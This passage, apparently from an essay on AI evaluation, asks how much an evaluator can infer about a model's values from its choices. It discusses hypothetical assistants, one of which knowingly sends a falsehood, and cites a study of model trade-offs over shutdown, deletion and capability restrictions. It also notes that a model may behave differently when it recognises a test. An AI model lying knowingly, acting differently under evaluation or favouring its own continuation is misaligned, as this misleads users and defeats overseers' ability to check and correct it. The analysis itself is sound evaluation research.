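An evaluator who knows the menu and sees consistent choices may still not know what caused them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that choices depend on both preferences and beliefs, so nobody can infer a preference from a choice without assuming something about what the chooser believed.

Bossert and Suzumura discuss an example of Sen's in which only a belief changes. A woman accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, she stays at home. Adding cocaine to the menu reverses her choice between tea and staying at home because she learns from the offer that people take cocaine at the house. Her ranking of the possible outcomes is the same in both cases. From best to worst, it is: tea in a house without drugs, staying at home, tea in a house where people take cocaine, and taking cocaine herself.

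An assistant's drafts can carry information in the same way. If it has one draft that answers a question and one that refuses, it may reasonably send the answer. If a third draft gives a different answer with equal confidence, the disagreement is a sign that the assistant may not know, and refusing becomes more attractive. If it then refuses, an evaluator who knows that the first answer was correct would record the refusal as both wrong and inconsistent with the earlier choice.

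M2, which differs from the target only in sending the falsehood *e* instead of the refusal *d*, raises a harder problem, because its choices are perfectly consistent. Two quite different assistants could make them:

- The first has exactly the target's values of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, but it thinks there is an even chance that *e* is true and therefore worth 3, like the correct answer *b*. It expects *e* to be worth 1.5 on average, which is more than a refusal and less than a partial answer.
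- The second knows that *e* is false and values the falsehood at 1.5 anyway.

Both assistants choose as M2 does on all 26 menus, so both are at a top-difference distance of 2 from the target. Only the second disagrees with the designers about what matters. No further menu made from these five replies could distinguish them, but telling them that *e* is false would, because the first would then start to refuse and the second would behave as before.

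Users receive the same falsehoods from both assistants, but the cause matters once something else changes. If the developer adds a search tool that exposes the false claim, only the first assistant stops making it. The cause also determines the repair. The first assistant needs better knowledge or better judgement of its own uncertainty, and more preference training might not help it.

Different value orderings can also lead to the same choices, as when one ties every option and another leaves every pair unranked. More often, the evaluator hasn't tried the menus that would reveal a difference. M3 differs from the target on only 4 of the 26 menus, none of which includes a correct reply, so a test that always included one would never separate the two.

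A model can choose consistently without having a fixed ordering. For example, it might prefer *b* to *c* when those are the only replies, but *c* to *b* whenever *a* is also available. If it always sends *a* when *a* is available, its choices never reveal the change.

The range of stakes in a test can also hide preferences. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, gave eight models trade-offs involving outcomes such as shutdown, deletion and restrictions on their abilities, and varied how much was at stake. The stakes had a statistically significant effect on the model's choices in only 23 of 48 combinations of model and topic. A model with no stable preferences would show no such effect, but neither would one with an absolute priority, since it would give the same answer at every level of stakes. Mikaelson and colleagues also report unstable switches between answers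 in 45.8 per cent of cases, which is more direct evidence of instability.

Evaluators can widen the range of menus and stakes, but they still observe the model's choices only during an evaluation. A model may choose differently when it recognises a test, so its choices could match the target on every test menu but depart from it in ordinary use.
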